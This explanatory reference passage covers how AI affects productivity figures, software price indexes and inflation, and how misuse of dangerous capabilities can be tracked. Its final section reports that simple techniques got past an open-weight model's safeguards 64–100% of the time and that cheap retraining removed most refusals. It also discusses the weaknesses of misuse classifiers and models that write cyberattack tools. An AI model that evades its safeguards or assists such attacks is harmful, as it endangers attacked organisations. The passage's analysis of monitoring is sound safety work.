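| Output per worker, counting the procedures | $100,000 | $100,000 | $106,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 4% in year 1 and then rises by about 10% in year 2. If the procedures are counted as output, it stays level in year 1 and rises by 6% in year 2. The official figures would therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it afterwards. On a graph, the dip and later rise look roughly like a J.

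Statisticians can also make a later error in measuring total factor productivity, which is the output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. In year 2 the new procedures help to produce the firm's output, much as a machine would. If they contribute 1 point of the 6% gain, only 5 points are unexplained, but statisticians who don't know the procedures exist would count all 6.

Firms would need to move an extra 1.5% of all working time into reorganisation for the J-curve to hide an AI gain of 0.5 points a year for three years. That is 36 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week, which is a lot but not absurd. The time would also have to keep increasing, because if it settled at 1.5%, measured output would stay too low but its growth rate would be correct again.

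Syverson says that for earlier technologies, the period of understatement could last well over a decade and the total error could exceed 10%. He thinks it is too early to know where AI is on its curve. This makes the explanation hard to test, because we would expect weak early growth whether a technology eventually raises productivity or never does. Measured productivity also hasn't dipped since 2022. It has grown faster than before, so any dip caused by AI would have to be hidden within that growth.

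The J-curve seems to fit embedded AI less well than AI that firms build their operations around. When the vendor switched on the assistant in the original accounting firm, nobody stopped serving clients to redesign anything. The firm saved 2% without the hidden investment, so there is no reason to expect measured productivity to dip first. The firm might gain much more by reorganising, but then its productivity would follow a J-curve too.

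### AI in American factories

The best direct evidence of an early dip comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey tens of thousands of factories about the years 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to data on the factories' performance. The AI systems covered included ones that learn from data to make predictions, such as spotting product defects. Their companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), found that 22.8% of factories used any AI in 2021.

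Factories that used more AI were at first less productive than similar ones. A rise of one standard deviation in the AI index was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. This comparison could be misleading if struggling factories were more likely to adopt AI, so McElheran and colleagues also estimated the effect using differences in whether a lack of AI skills had limited a factory's use of AI. That method gave a loss of about 44%. This estimate applies only to factories whose decision to use AI depended on having those skills, and they don't consider it representative of firms that were ready for AI. Its size also raises doubts about whether the method isolates the effect of AI. The 1.33% estimate is safer for a typical factory.

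The researchers saw signs of real disruption in factories that used AI, which accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. In older factories, about half of the productivity loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well before. McElheran and colleagues therefore attribute the dip to costly adjustment and "not just mismeasurement". Some of the output these factories lost was never made up, unlike the lost client work in the accounting firm's table, which was replaced by a useful asset that nobody counted.

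Early adopters that survived did better later. Among younger factories, a one standard deviation rise in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Employment grew by 0.8% with greater AI use, while manufacturing employment overall fell by 1.5%. But the performance data end in 2022 and don't record when each factory adopted AI, so the researchers can't estimate how long the dip lasts. The results also cover older kinds of AI connected to machinery, which are much harder to install and abandon than an assistant in a spreadsheet.

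American manufacturing as a whole shows no late surge in labour productivity, which was 0.1% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

### Could official statistics miss the output?

Economists have long debated whether digital technology produces benefits that official statistics miss. After American productivity growth slowed in about 2004, some suggested that the slowdown was largely an illusion, because the figures missed the value of smartphones, social networks and free online services. Syverson tested this in a 2016 paper. He calculated that without the slowdown, output in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. If mismeasurement was the cause, people must have been receiving that much extra value that the statistics missed.

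He found four problems with this idea:

- Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown had no relation to how much digital technology a country made or used.
- The largest estimate of the value people got from internet technology was about a third of the missing $2.7 trillion, and most were less than a tenth.
- To fill the gap, the real revenue of digital industries would have to have grown by five times as much as the official figures showed.
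- National income had exceeded measured output since 2004, as it would if firms paid workers to make things they gave away. But this had begun in 1998, during the productivity boom, and the extra income was profits rather than wages.

In the same year, the economists Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf argued in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* that statistics had also understated improvements in computers before the slowdown. America made more of its own computers then, so correcting the error would raise growth more in the boom years than afterwards and make the slowdown look worse. They also pointed out that people get much of the benefit of free services outside work, and productivity statistics aren't designed to measure that benefit.

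The strongest argument in 2016 against blaming the productivity slowdown on mismeasurement was the amount of missing output, and it doesn't carry over to AI. By Syverson's estimate, mismeasurement had to account for 15% of national output, while the largest estimate of the internet's unmeasured value was about 5%. The time that workers say AI saves them is worth about 2% of output, and an error of that size could easily go unnoticed. There is also no slowdown to explain this time, so mismeasurement doesn't have to account for trillions of dollars.

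Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf's argument applies better to AI. Statistics have always missed some improvements, so they would understate AI's effect on growth only if they now miss more than they used to. Their point about people's own time also applies to a free summary of a family email thread, which may be useful but isn't part of business output. Gains in state schools are missing because the main productivity series leaves out government, non-profit bodies and households. It covers only businesses outside farming, which make up about 76% of the economy.

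National productivity statistics can capture a gain from AI at work even when they miss the improvement in the software itself. If an accounting firm's office suite improves but its price stays the same, price statisticians may not record the improvement as extra output from the software vendor. But if the firm then prepares more accounts with the same staff, that extra output can still appear in the figures for accountancy. The gain is missing from the national total only if statisticians miss it there too.

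Productivity statistics could miss the gains from AI in an industry that charges by the hour. Suppose an accounting firm does last year's work in 4% fewer hours and bills clients at the same hourly rate. Its revenue also falls by 4%. If the deflator (the price index that turns revenue into a quantity of output) follows hourly rates, the firm's measured output falls by 4% and its measured productivity doesn't change. If the deflator follows the price of a completed set of accounts, it falls by 4%, measured output stays the same and measured productivity rises by 4.2%.

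## What happens in price statistics when an old product gains an AI feature?

Statisticians turn spending on software into a quantity by dividing it by a deflator:

real output = spending / price index

A hypothetical accounting firm pays $12,000 a year for its office suite both before and after the vendor adds an AI assistant. If the price index stays at 100, the vendor's measured real output stays at $12,000, and the improvement doesn't count toward it. If statisticians judged that the assistant made the suite 10% better, they would treat the unchanged price as a price cut, a correction called quality adjustment. The index would fall to 100 / 1.1, or about 90.9, and the vendor's measured real output would rise to $13,200.

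When the buyer is a business that treats its subscription as a running cost, the correction mostly moves growth from one industry to another. Statisticians subtract the software from the accounting firm's output, so an extra $1,200 of output at the vendor is also an extra $1,200 of input at the firm. National output changes directly only when the software counts as investment or goes to a final buyer such as a household, which is the best-documented case.

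### Following the same product

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the American consumer price index (CPI). For most products, its staff check the price of the same item every month and choose a substitute only when that item is no longer available. This matched-model method prevents a switch to a different product from looking like a change in price.

In *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain that the method once captured some improvements in software as well. Suppose version 1 of a program costs $100. Version 2 comes out at the same price, and shops cut version 1 to $80 to clear it. The index follows version 1, so it falls by 20%. Nobody has tested version 2, but buyers' reluctance to pay full price for version 1 gives a rough measure of how much better version 2 is.

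When a vendor updates subscription software, every subscriber gets the new version and the old one is no longer sold, so it can't be discounted. If a $10 plan improves every month at the same price, the index doesn't change. If the vendor then raises the price to $13, the index for that plan rises by 30%, however much the software has improved for subscribers.

A flat fee can also hide a change in quantity. Each AI request uses computing power that the vendor pays for, so the vendor may raise the fee because subscribers are making more requests. Suppose the plan is purely an AI service, and subscribers go from 20 requests a month at $10 to 40 requests at $13. The index would show a 30% price increase, although the price per request fell from 50 cents to 32.5 cents.

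Price statisticians have a method for handling rapid improvement in computers. According to BLS's *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, its staff switch to a newer computer of the same class even when the old one is still on sale. They then adjust for the difference using the prices of five kinds of component, including the processor, memory and monitor, which BLS updates every month. A language model inside a word processor has no comparable list of priced components. The nearest equivalent is the price a developer charges per token, but a better model may cost the same per token as the one it replaces, in which case this method would show no improvement.

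The CPI makes no explicit quality adjustment for software at all.

### Three dollars more for Microsoft 365

On 16 January 2025, Microsoft added Copilot to its consumer office subscriptions and raised their American prices. The Personal plan went from $6.99 to $9.99 a month (43%) and the Family plan from $9.99 to $12.99 (30%). For a limited time, existing subscribers could switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price.

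How much of the 43% was inflation depends on what Copilot was worth:

| Treatment of the Personal plan | Price change | Change in real quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Same product, no quality adjustment | +43% | None |
| Copilot valued at $1 a month | +25% | +14% |
| Copilot valued at $3 a month | None | +43% |
| Copilot valued at $5 a month | −17% | +72% |

Spending per subscriber rises by 43% in every row. In the second row, a plan worth $7.99 at the old prices now costs $9.99, a 25% price rise. If statisticians had followed the Classic plan as the continuing product, they would have recorded no price change.

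Some subscribers may have kept paying even though Copilot wasn't worth $3 to them, because switching plans takes some effort and requires knowing that the cheaper plan exists.

BLS doesn't publish which products it prices, so the effect of this increase on the index is unknown, but the timing suggests that it may have raised the index. Software prices set a record in the four months to April 2025, a period that includes Microsoft's announcement. A much larger rise followed a year later.

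### A 73% rise in software prices

The second main American measure of consumer prices is the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, uses it to calculate real consumer spending. Until the autumn of 2026, the BEA took its price index for "computer software and accessories" directly from the CPI.

That index had fallen by an average of 5.3% a year. The Federal Reserve's *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation, Accessible Data*, which describes the note's charts in words, gives its level as about 250 in 2000 and 65 by 2025. The decline levelled off in early 2024, and between November 2025 and March 2026 the index rose at an annual rate of 73.1%.

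Prices actually rose about 20% over the four months, which looks larger when expressed as an annual rate of about 73% (1.20³ ≈ 1.73). They had also dropped sharply not long before. Barbarino and colleagues report the category's contribution to goods inflation over the full twelve months to March, which implies a price rise of only about 10%.

Even so, the surge had a visible effect on inflation. Software and accessories make up only 1.2% of core PCE, which excludes food and energy, but they contributed 0.66 percentage points of its 4.38% annual rate. The price series was made for the CPI, yet the category's weight in core PCE is over thirty times its 0.035% weight in core CPI. The weights differ because the agencies use different sources. BLS takes the CPI weights from a household survey, in which the average household reported spending about $35 a year on software, apps and portable storage.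 For PCE, BEA starts from what businesses say they sell to consumers.

### From 74% to 31%

Barbarino and colleagues suspected that the surge was partly measurement error, because the CPI category includes flash drives and blank discs, which the PCE category doesn't, and because prices weren't adjusted for quality while vendors were adding AI to their products. They estimated the size of both errors.

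1. They searched online shops and found that flash drives had gone up 69% since November. Blank DVDs had changed by −1%, CDs by 0% and Blu-ray discs by 10%. The plain average of the four is 19.5%, or 70.6% at an annual rate.
2. A statistical model suggested that storage made up 30% of the CPI category and software the other 70%. Storage therefore contributed 0.30 × 70.6, or about 21.1 points.
3. That left 73.1 − 21.1 = 52.0 points for software. Since software was 70% of the basket, its own price must have risen by 52.0 / 0.70 = 74.3%.
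4. To estimate how much AI had improved, they compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over roughly the same months. Across 117 comparisons of benchmark scores, the average improvement was 39.4%.
5. They assumed that a quarter of this reached consumer software, which is 9.85% in four months. Compounded over a year, that is 1.0985³ = 1.326, or 32.6%.
6. The quality-adjusted change in software prices was then 1.743 / 1.326 − 1 = 31.45%.

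They multiplied this by software's 70% share to get 22.0% for the whole category, with the storage taken out. On that basis, core inflation would have been 3.96% instead of 4.38%.

If half of the benchmark gain reached consumers, the improvement would be 19.7% in four months, or 71.5% over a year (1.197³ = 1.715). Adjusted for that improvement, software prices would have risen by 1.6% (1.743 / 1.715 − 1) and the category's prices by 1.1%, so almost the entire surge would have reflected better software.

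### Testing the calculation

The correction for storage has a flaw. Barbarino and colleagues get 52% by subtracting storage's contribution but leaving software at 70% of the basket, as if the other 30% were something whose price hadn't changed. A basket of software alone has to give software a weight of 100%. By this reference's calculation, that basket would show a rise of 74.3%, slightly more than the published 73.1%. Storage rose by 70.6%, less than the basket as a whole, so removing it can't lower the average.

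The weights may still not match what people spend. The plain average in step 1 gives discs three quarters of the weight in the storage component, though people probably spend far more on flash drives. In the household survey, portable memory accounts for 11% of spending in the category. If all of that went on flash drives, software prices alone would have risen by about 14% in four months, or 48% at an annual rate. This correction would be worthwhile, but it comes from different assumptions about storage.

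The quality adjustment has a larger effect. The last row of the table below extends it to the case where consumers get the whole benchmark gain. The fall of about 36% for software alone in that row is again this reference's own calculation (1.743 / 1.394³ − 1).

| Share of benchmark gain reaching consumers | Improvement, annual rate | Price of software alone | Category, as the Fed note calculates it |
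|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | +74.3% | +52.0% |
| A quarter | 33% | +31.5% | +22.0% |
| Half | 72% | +1.6% | +1.1% |
| All | 171% | −36% | Not given |

At a share of about 52%, software prices wouldn't have changed. At 57%, they would have fallen by 5.3% a year, exactly the old trend. Shares between zero and 57% therefore produce everything from record inflation to the old trend, and Barbarino and colleagues have no measurement of the true share. They chose a quarter as a cautious assumption, because they think the benchmark gain is likely an upper limit on the quality gain. Their conclusion that measurement error explains "a quarter to well over a half" of the category's contribution to core inflation therefore has little support at either end. The lower figure comes from the storage correction, and the upper one from the assumed share.

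The direction of the error is easier to defend, because a price index with no quality adjustment overstates inflation when a paid product improves, and some paid software did gain useful AI features in those months.

### What a higher benchmark score is worth

A percentage improvement in a benchmark score depends on how hard the benchmark is. A model that goes from 10% to 20% correct improves by 100%, while one that goes from 80% to 90% improves by 12.5%, even though both solve ten more problems in every hundred and the second makes half as many mistakes as before. An average over 117 such comparisons can therefore change a lot when researchers add hard tests or drop easy ones.

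The result also depends on which company's model the product uses. The average gain was 56.5% for OpenAI's models, 38.3% for Anthropic's and 25.3% for Google's. If a quarter of the gain reached consumers, software prices would have risen by 17% using OpenAI's figure and by 45% using Google's. The CPI category also includes video games and phone apps, and some consumer software contains no language model. If half of spending went on products without AI, the other products would have to pass on half of the benchmark gain for the average to be a quarter.

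Barbarino and colleagues reply that skills such as coding and mathematics also underlie everyday features like spreadsheet formulas. That is reasonable for formulas, but someone who uses the assistant to write a thank-you letter probably got an adequate letter from the old model and gains nothing from the new model's better mathematics.

Benchmarks could also understate the value of an improvement. In the accounting firm, the stronger model saves a second person's time. If each employee costs $60,000 a year, the firm gains up to $60,000 from an upgrade to a $12,000 product. No plausible percentage change in a test score would produce that figure, because the score doesn't include the value of the user's time.

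Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes that statisticians experiment with using benchmark scores, reliability measures and user ratings to adjust software price indexes. Reliability on ordinary tasks seems the most promising of these, because a household benefits more from a budget assistant that stops making mistakes than from one that can now solve olympiad problems.

### Asking the market, or asking the user

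A hedonic index estimates the value of each feature from the prices of products that have it and products that don't. In its simplest form:

log(price) = a + b × storage + c × AI assistant

Suppose that office suites with an assistant cost 20% more than otherwise similar ones. When a $10 suite gains an assistant at no extra charge, statisticians would divide its price by 1.2, giving a quality-adjusted price of $8.33, a drop of 17%. Barbarino and colleagues cite 2004 work by the economists White, Abel, Berndt and Monroe that already built indexes of this kind for operating systems and office suites.

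Estimating an AI assistant's value from price differences works only while products with and without one are both on sale. Once every major suite includes an assistant, there is no difference left to measure. The $3 gap between Microsoft's Classic and Copilot plans was useful evidence, but only existing subscribers could choose between them, and only for a while. A yes-or-no variable for "AI assistant" would also miss an unannounced model change, since the answer is yes before and after. Statisticians would need to measure how good the assistant is, with benchmarks or a test panel run on the product itself.

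Researchers can instead estimate how much people value a feature by offering users different sums to give it up for a month and seeing who accepts. If half of the users would give up Copilot for $4 and half would want more, the typical user values it at about $4 a month. The answer depends on the alternatives, because a person who can open a free chatbot won't ask much to give up a paid one. Researchers also can't simply add these values up, because someone might give up either of two writing assistants for $1 but want $20 to give up both.

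Willingness-to-pay studies measure something broader than real output because they include consumer surplus, the benefit a buyer gets beyond the price. If Copilot is worth $4 to a subscriber who pays $3 for it, the surplus is $1. Real output isn't meant to include all of that surplus, so these studies are better suited to measuring how much people benefit from AI features than how much software the economy produced.

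### The official change and the latest prices

BEA has changed its deflator for consumer software, though not to account for AI. Its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced that a composite would replace the CPI. The composite combines the same CPI series with producer price indexes (which track what sellers receive) for game publishing and for hosting and related services. BEA's stated reason was to better match the mix of products in the category. BEA (2026) confirmed the plan in August. The update would begin on 30 September and revise most figures back to the start of 2021.

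This change addresses the mismatch that Barbarino and colleagues identified, and does so more soundly than their subtraction. About 16% of the PCE category in 2017 was data processing and hosting, which the CPI series doesn't track. Producer prices for those services have risen by an average of 1.9% a year since the pandemic. If they had risen at that rate while software rose by 74.3%, the category would have risen by about 63% (0.84 × 74.3 + 0.16 × 1.9). The true effect also depends on game prices and the weights BEA uses. The research group Employ America expected the combined effect of this change and those to legal and investment services to be lower measured inflation.

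The announcement contains no quality adjustment for AI features, so a subscription that improves at the same price will still add nothing to the CPI part of the composite.

The surge continued into the spring, before the change. O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, reports that the PCE index for software and accessories was 14.5% higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, the largest increase since the series began in 1977. Producer prices for application software were up 8.5%, also a record. The producer price index excludes flash drives, so storage can't be the whole explanation.

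The CPI for software and accessories has since fallen, by 2.2% in August 2026 and by 1.5% in October, according to the latest BLS figures. The standard error for October is 1.27 points, so the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, and even the direction of the October change is uncertain. Most CPI categories have no twelve-month comparison for October 2026 because a lapse in government funding stopped BLS from collecting survey data in October 2025 (BLS, 2026). Overall PCE inflation was 3.8% over the year to October, and 3.3% without food and energy, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026).

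Errors in software prices have a modest but not trivial effect on measured economic growth. Software and accessories make up a little over 1% of consumer spending. If the deflator overstated their price rise by 10 percentage points in a year, measured growth in real consumer spending would be about 0.1 points too low. GDP growth would be about 0.07 points too low, since consumer spending is roughly two thirds of GDP.

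### Features without a price

A better deflator can't help when there is no spending to deflate, as with a free email account, because zero dollars divided by any price index is zero. It can help with an office suite, where a free new feature improves something people pay for.

Measured output can fall when a paid feature becomes free. Suppose a million households each pay $10 a month for a tool that drafts emails, and the vendor then gives it to everyone. Spending falls by $120 million a year. Ideally the deflator would fall too, but a matched-model index can't easily handle a price of zero, and the tool would probably drop out of the sample. Real consumption would then appear to shrink, although the original users have lost nothing and millions of others have gained the tool. Google made a change of this kind in January 2026, when Help Me Write became free, though its paid plans also included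 other things.

Time that people save at home with free and bundled features is generally missing from measured output and income. Brookings extends this to all time saved with such features, which is too broad for AI at work, where the saved time can still become extra output that clients pay for.

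## Do these measures help to track dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous capability is one that could help someone cause severe harm, such as a major cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. Such a capability can spread without changing any economic measure, because these measures describe what most people do with AI, or the combined effect of their use across a firm or a country, and severe misuse could come from very few people.

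Suppose a vendor installs a stronger model in an office suite with 10 million users. Half of them save 4% of their hours with it, and ten people use it to help break into other companies' computers. Without those ten, the average saving would be the same to five decimal places. The invented accounting firm would also miss a dangerous capability. The model it received in month 7 might be good at finding security flaws in software, but no accountant would ask it to do that, and the firm's monthly test panel contains only accounting tasks.

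Tracking a dangerous capability means answering four separate questions:

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | What economic measures show |
|---|---|---|
| What does the product let a determined user do? | Tests in which experts try to get the most out of it | What typical users do with it |
| How many people can reach it? | Accounts with the feature switched on, copies of the model downloaded | How many people use it for work |
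| Which safeguards apply? | Tests of refusals, filters and account checks | Nothing |
| Does harm occur? | Investigated incidents | Nothing, unless the losses are enormous |

The answers can change independently. A vendor can install a more capable model and tighten its filters on the same day, which may make the product safer. The vendor can also extend an unchanged feature to a hundred times as many people.

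Task exposure scores are somewhat relevant to dangerous capabilities, because they start from what AI could do. They also cover some security work, since companies employ people to test their own defences by attacking them. But a score measures whether AI could halve the time an average worker needs for a task. The worry about misuse is mostly that AI could let someone do something they couldn't do before, or do it against many more targets.

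### One dangerous session in a million

Usage logs record what individuals do, so they could in principle contain the dangerous cases. The difficulty is finding them. If a share p of sessions is dangerous, and researchers draw n sessions at random:

chance of at least one dangerous session = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one session in a million is dangerous, a sample of a million sessions has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A 95% chance requires a sample of three million. The January edition of the Anthropic Economic Index sampled a million chat conversations, so a study of that size would find no dangerous sessions more than a third of the time.

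Finding no dangerous sessions in a sample is also weak evidence of safety. If researchers find none in n sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Finding none in a million sessions is therefore compatible with a rate of three in a million, which would mean 3,000 dangerous sessions a month on a service that handles a billion sessions a month.

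Privacy rules make rare activities even harder to see in published data. Anthropic includes a task only if it appears in at least 15 conversations, so an activity that makes up one conversation in a million would need a sample of about 15 million to have an even chance of being included. The rule makes sense for economic statistics, but it removes the rare cases that matter for misuse.

A company can avoid the sampling problem by having software screen every session. It then has to deal with false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches every dangerous session but also wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. In a million sessions:

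true alarms = 1

false alarms = 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

When true cases are very rare, a classifier that is right about 99.9% of harmless sessions can still be wrong about almost every session it flags. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, finding one true case among 1,000 alarms takes about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work.

A second check that clears 99% of the harmless sessions flagged by the first would leave ten false alarms for each true case. But if each check misses 10% of dangerous sessions, the two together catch only 81%. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but in practice a harmless session that one classifier wrongly flags is likely to be flagged by another.

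Counting alarms by account rather than judging each session separately also helps. Suppose a company screens ten million sessions from 500,000 accounts, with 20 sessions each, and one account produces ten dangerous sessions. Judging each session separately produces about 10,000 false alarms. If the company investigates only accounts with three or more alarms, it would on average investigate fewer than one harmless account by chance, and a classifier that catches 90% of dangerous sessions would almost certainly flag the dangerous account.

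In practice, however, false alarms cluster around particular users. A professional security tester may trigger the classifier every day, and the logs may not show whether a client gave permission. The method also requires the company to connect sessions to people, but a model developer often sees all the users of another vendor's product as a single customer.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

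The time between a closed model and an open-weight one that performs as well is a rough measure of how long a capability stays behind enforceable safeguards. The best models are usually closed, meaning people can use them only through a service the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model on their own machines and modify it, and the developer can't monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it.

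The *International AI Safety Report* put this lag at less than a year in its November 2025 update. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave a range of 4 to 8 months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on other organisations' data.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated company networks. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released in June. On the short tasks it matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between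 January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

GLM-5.2 was also cheaper. AISI estimates that a long run against a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled. A determined user could therefore afford nearly twice as many attempts on the same budget.

Other organisations have found different lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, most based on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's counterpart to AISI, also tested GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* looks at its successor, GLM-5.3.

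| Published | Source | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| December 2025 | AISI | General ability, others' data | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
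| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The table can't be read as a trend because the tests differ, and the choice of test affects the measured lag considerably. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, or the answers may have leaked into the training data. If so, public benchmarks overstate what open-weight models can do. On cybersecurity, the lag seems to be about half a year, give or take a couple of months.

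The lag in cybersecurity matters more than usual in 2026 because closed models improved so much that spring. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, and restricted it to selected organisations that defend software. Five months later, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that an open-weight model had strong abilities of the same kind. Barry's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag is slightly more reassuring. CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 by 17 September, so the estimate puts it level with closed models from mid-March at the latest, before Mythos was announced. GLM-5.3 may therefore be less capable than Mythos at the same tasks.

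GLM-5.3 came with safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic ran this test and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison. Regardless of the test's results, people who hold a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing.

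Average success rates understate what a persistent attacker can do. NIST (2026), the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks are harder to attack than this suggests, because the simulated one had no active defenders, included a route deliberately built for the attacker, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the second.

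The lag also doesn't show how many people will use an open-weight model once it is out, or for what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* addresses this indirectly. It finds that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development.

### Chinese models inside American products

Legitimate use of open-weight models is also hard to trace. In April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating American companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results on 20 November in the names of the committees' Republican chairmen. The report itself, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee, finds that use is already widespread but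 that much of it is hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash, two of the three companies the investigators examined closely, had paid Chinese developers nothing. An index based on payments to AI companies, such as Ramp's, would therefore miss their use of Chinese models, however extensive it was.

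The third company, Anysphere, makes Cursor, a popular program for writing code. It built its own-brand model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Programmers who used Cursor could have answered a survey about AI honestly without knowing whose model they were using.

Download counts are a partial substitute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairmen report that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. But a company can download a model once and use it for 80,000 conversations a day, and a student may download ten and never run them. DoorDash's own figures are more informative. It had used 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation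 for each. Few companies would publish such a list outside an investigation.

The chairmen worry mainly about dependence on China, which is a separate issue from dangerous capabilities. A customer service assistant at Airbnb doesn't help guests carry out attacks, whichever country its model comes from. An American open-weight model with strong cyber abilities would spread in the same untraceable way. The report is relevant to dangerous capabilities where it covers safeguards. Bot Mutiny says the report cites an assessment in which retraining, at an estimated cost of $4,400, cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

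The chairmen also write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the estimates of 4 to 7 and 6 to 7 months together range from below six months to above it.

### Software vulnerabilities as a test case

If capability tests and user counts both leave gaps, another option is to look at outcomes. Cybersecurity has an unusually good public record of one outcome, the exploitation of security flaws in software. Reported flaws normally get a number in a shared catalogue, and researchers track which ones attackers go on to exploit.

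Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

More entries don't mean that software has become less secure, because most of the flaws existed before anybody found them, and software makers can fix the flaws they know about. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

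The steady 1.4% is less comforting than it looks. Suppose people report 1,000 flaws one year and attackers exploit 14 of them. The next year AI helps defenders find 1,000 more that no attacker would have bothered with. If attackers did nothing new, the share would fall to 0.7%. For it to stay at 1.4%, they must exploit 28. Applied to the real counts, a constant share gives:

2025: 1.4% × 48,150 ≈ 670 exploited flaws

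2026, to mid-November: 1.4% × 100,222 ≈ 1,400 exploited flaws

So exploitation seems to have doubled along with discovery. Google's figures show a smaller increase. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is a rise of two thirds in the monthly rate. Google's total for 2025 is about a fifth of the 670 that VulnCheck's share implies, presumably because the two organisations define exploitation differently, so it is better to follow this indicator using one source.

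Neither series shows how much of the increase AI caused. You can't tell from an exploited flaw alone whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. Attackers could be busier for other reasons, and a longer list of published flaws gives them more to choose from even if they work as before. The Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes the increase mainly to attackers who quickly exploit serious flaws after disclosure, rather than to a large number of previously unknown ones. AI could well speed up that work. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. That result doesn't show how often attackers have done this.

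The count of flaws can also change with how people report them. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, but VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with only 442 catalogue entries by 9 November. Finders may have reported some of the others under their own names, and many are probably still waiting for a fix. The catalogue therefore lags behind discovery by an unknown amount. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks the counts down by reporting organisation, so readers can at least check whether a jump comes from a single contributor.

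Counts of published attack code can also mislead, because AI produces many fakes. VulnCheck's staff had reviewed over 17,800 supposed attack programs and write-ups by mid-August. Peterson (2026) says in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the staff most often rejected GitHub entries because they contained no attack code. A rising count could mean that more people can write attacks, or only that more people can generate text about them.

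Totals also give every flaw the same weight. One flaw in a program that every hospital uses can do more damage than 500 in programs that nobody runs. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends that security teams prioritize flaws by exploitation, exposure and business impact as well as by severity score. People who monitor dangerous capabilities need similar detail, but most of it is in private incident files.

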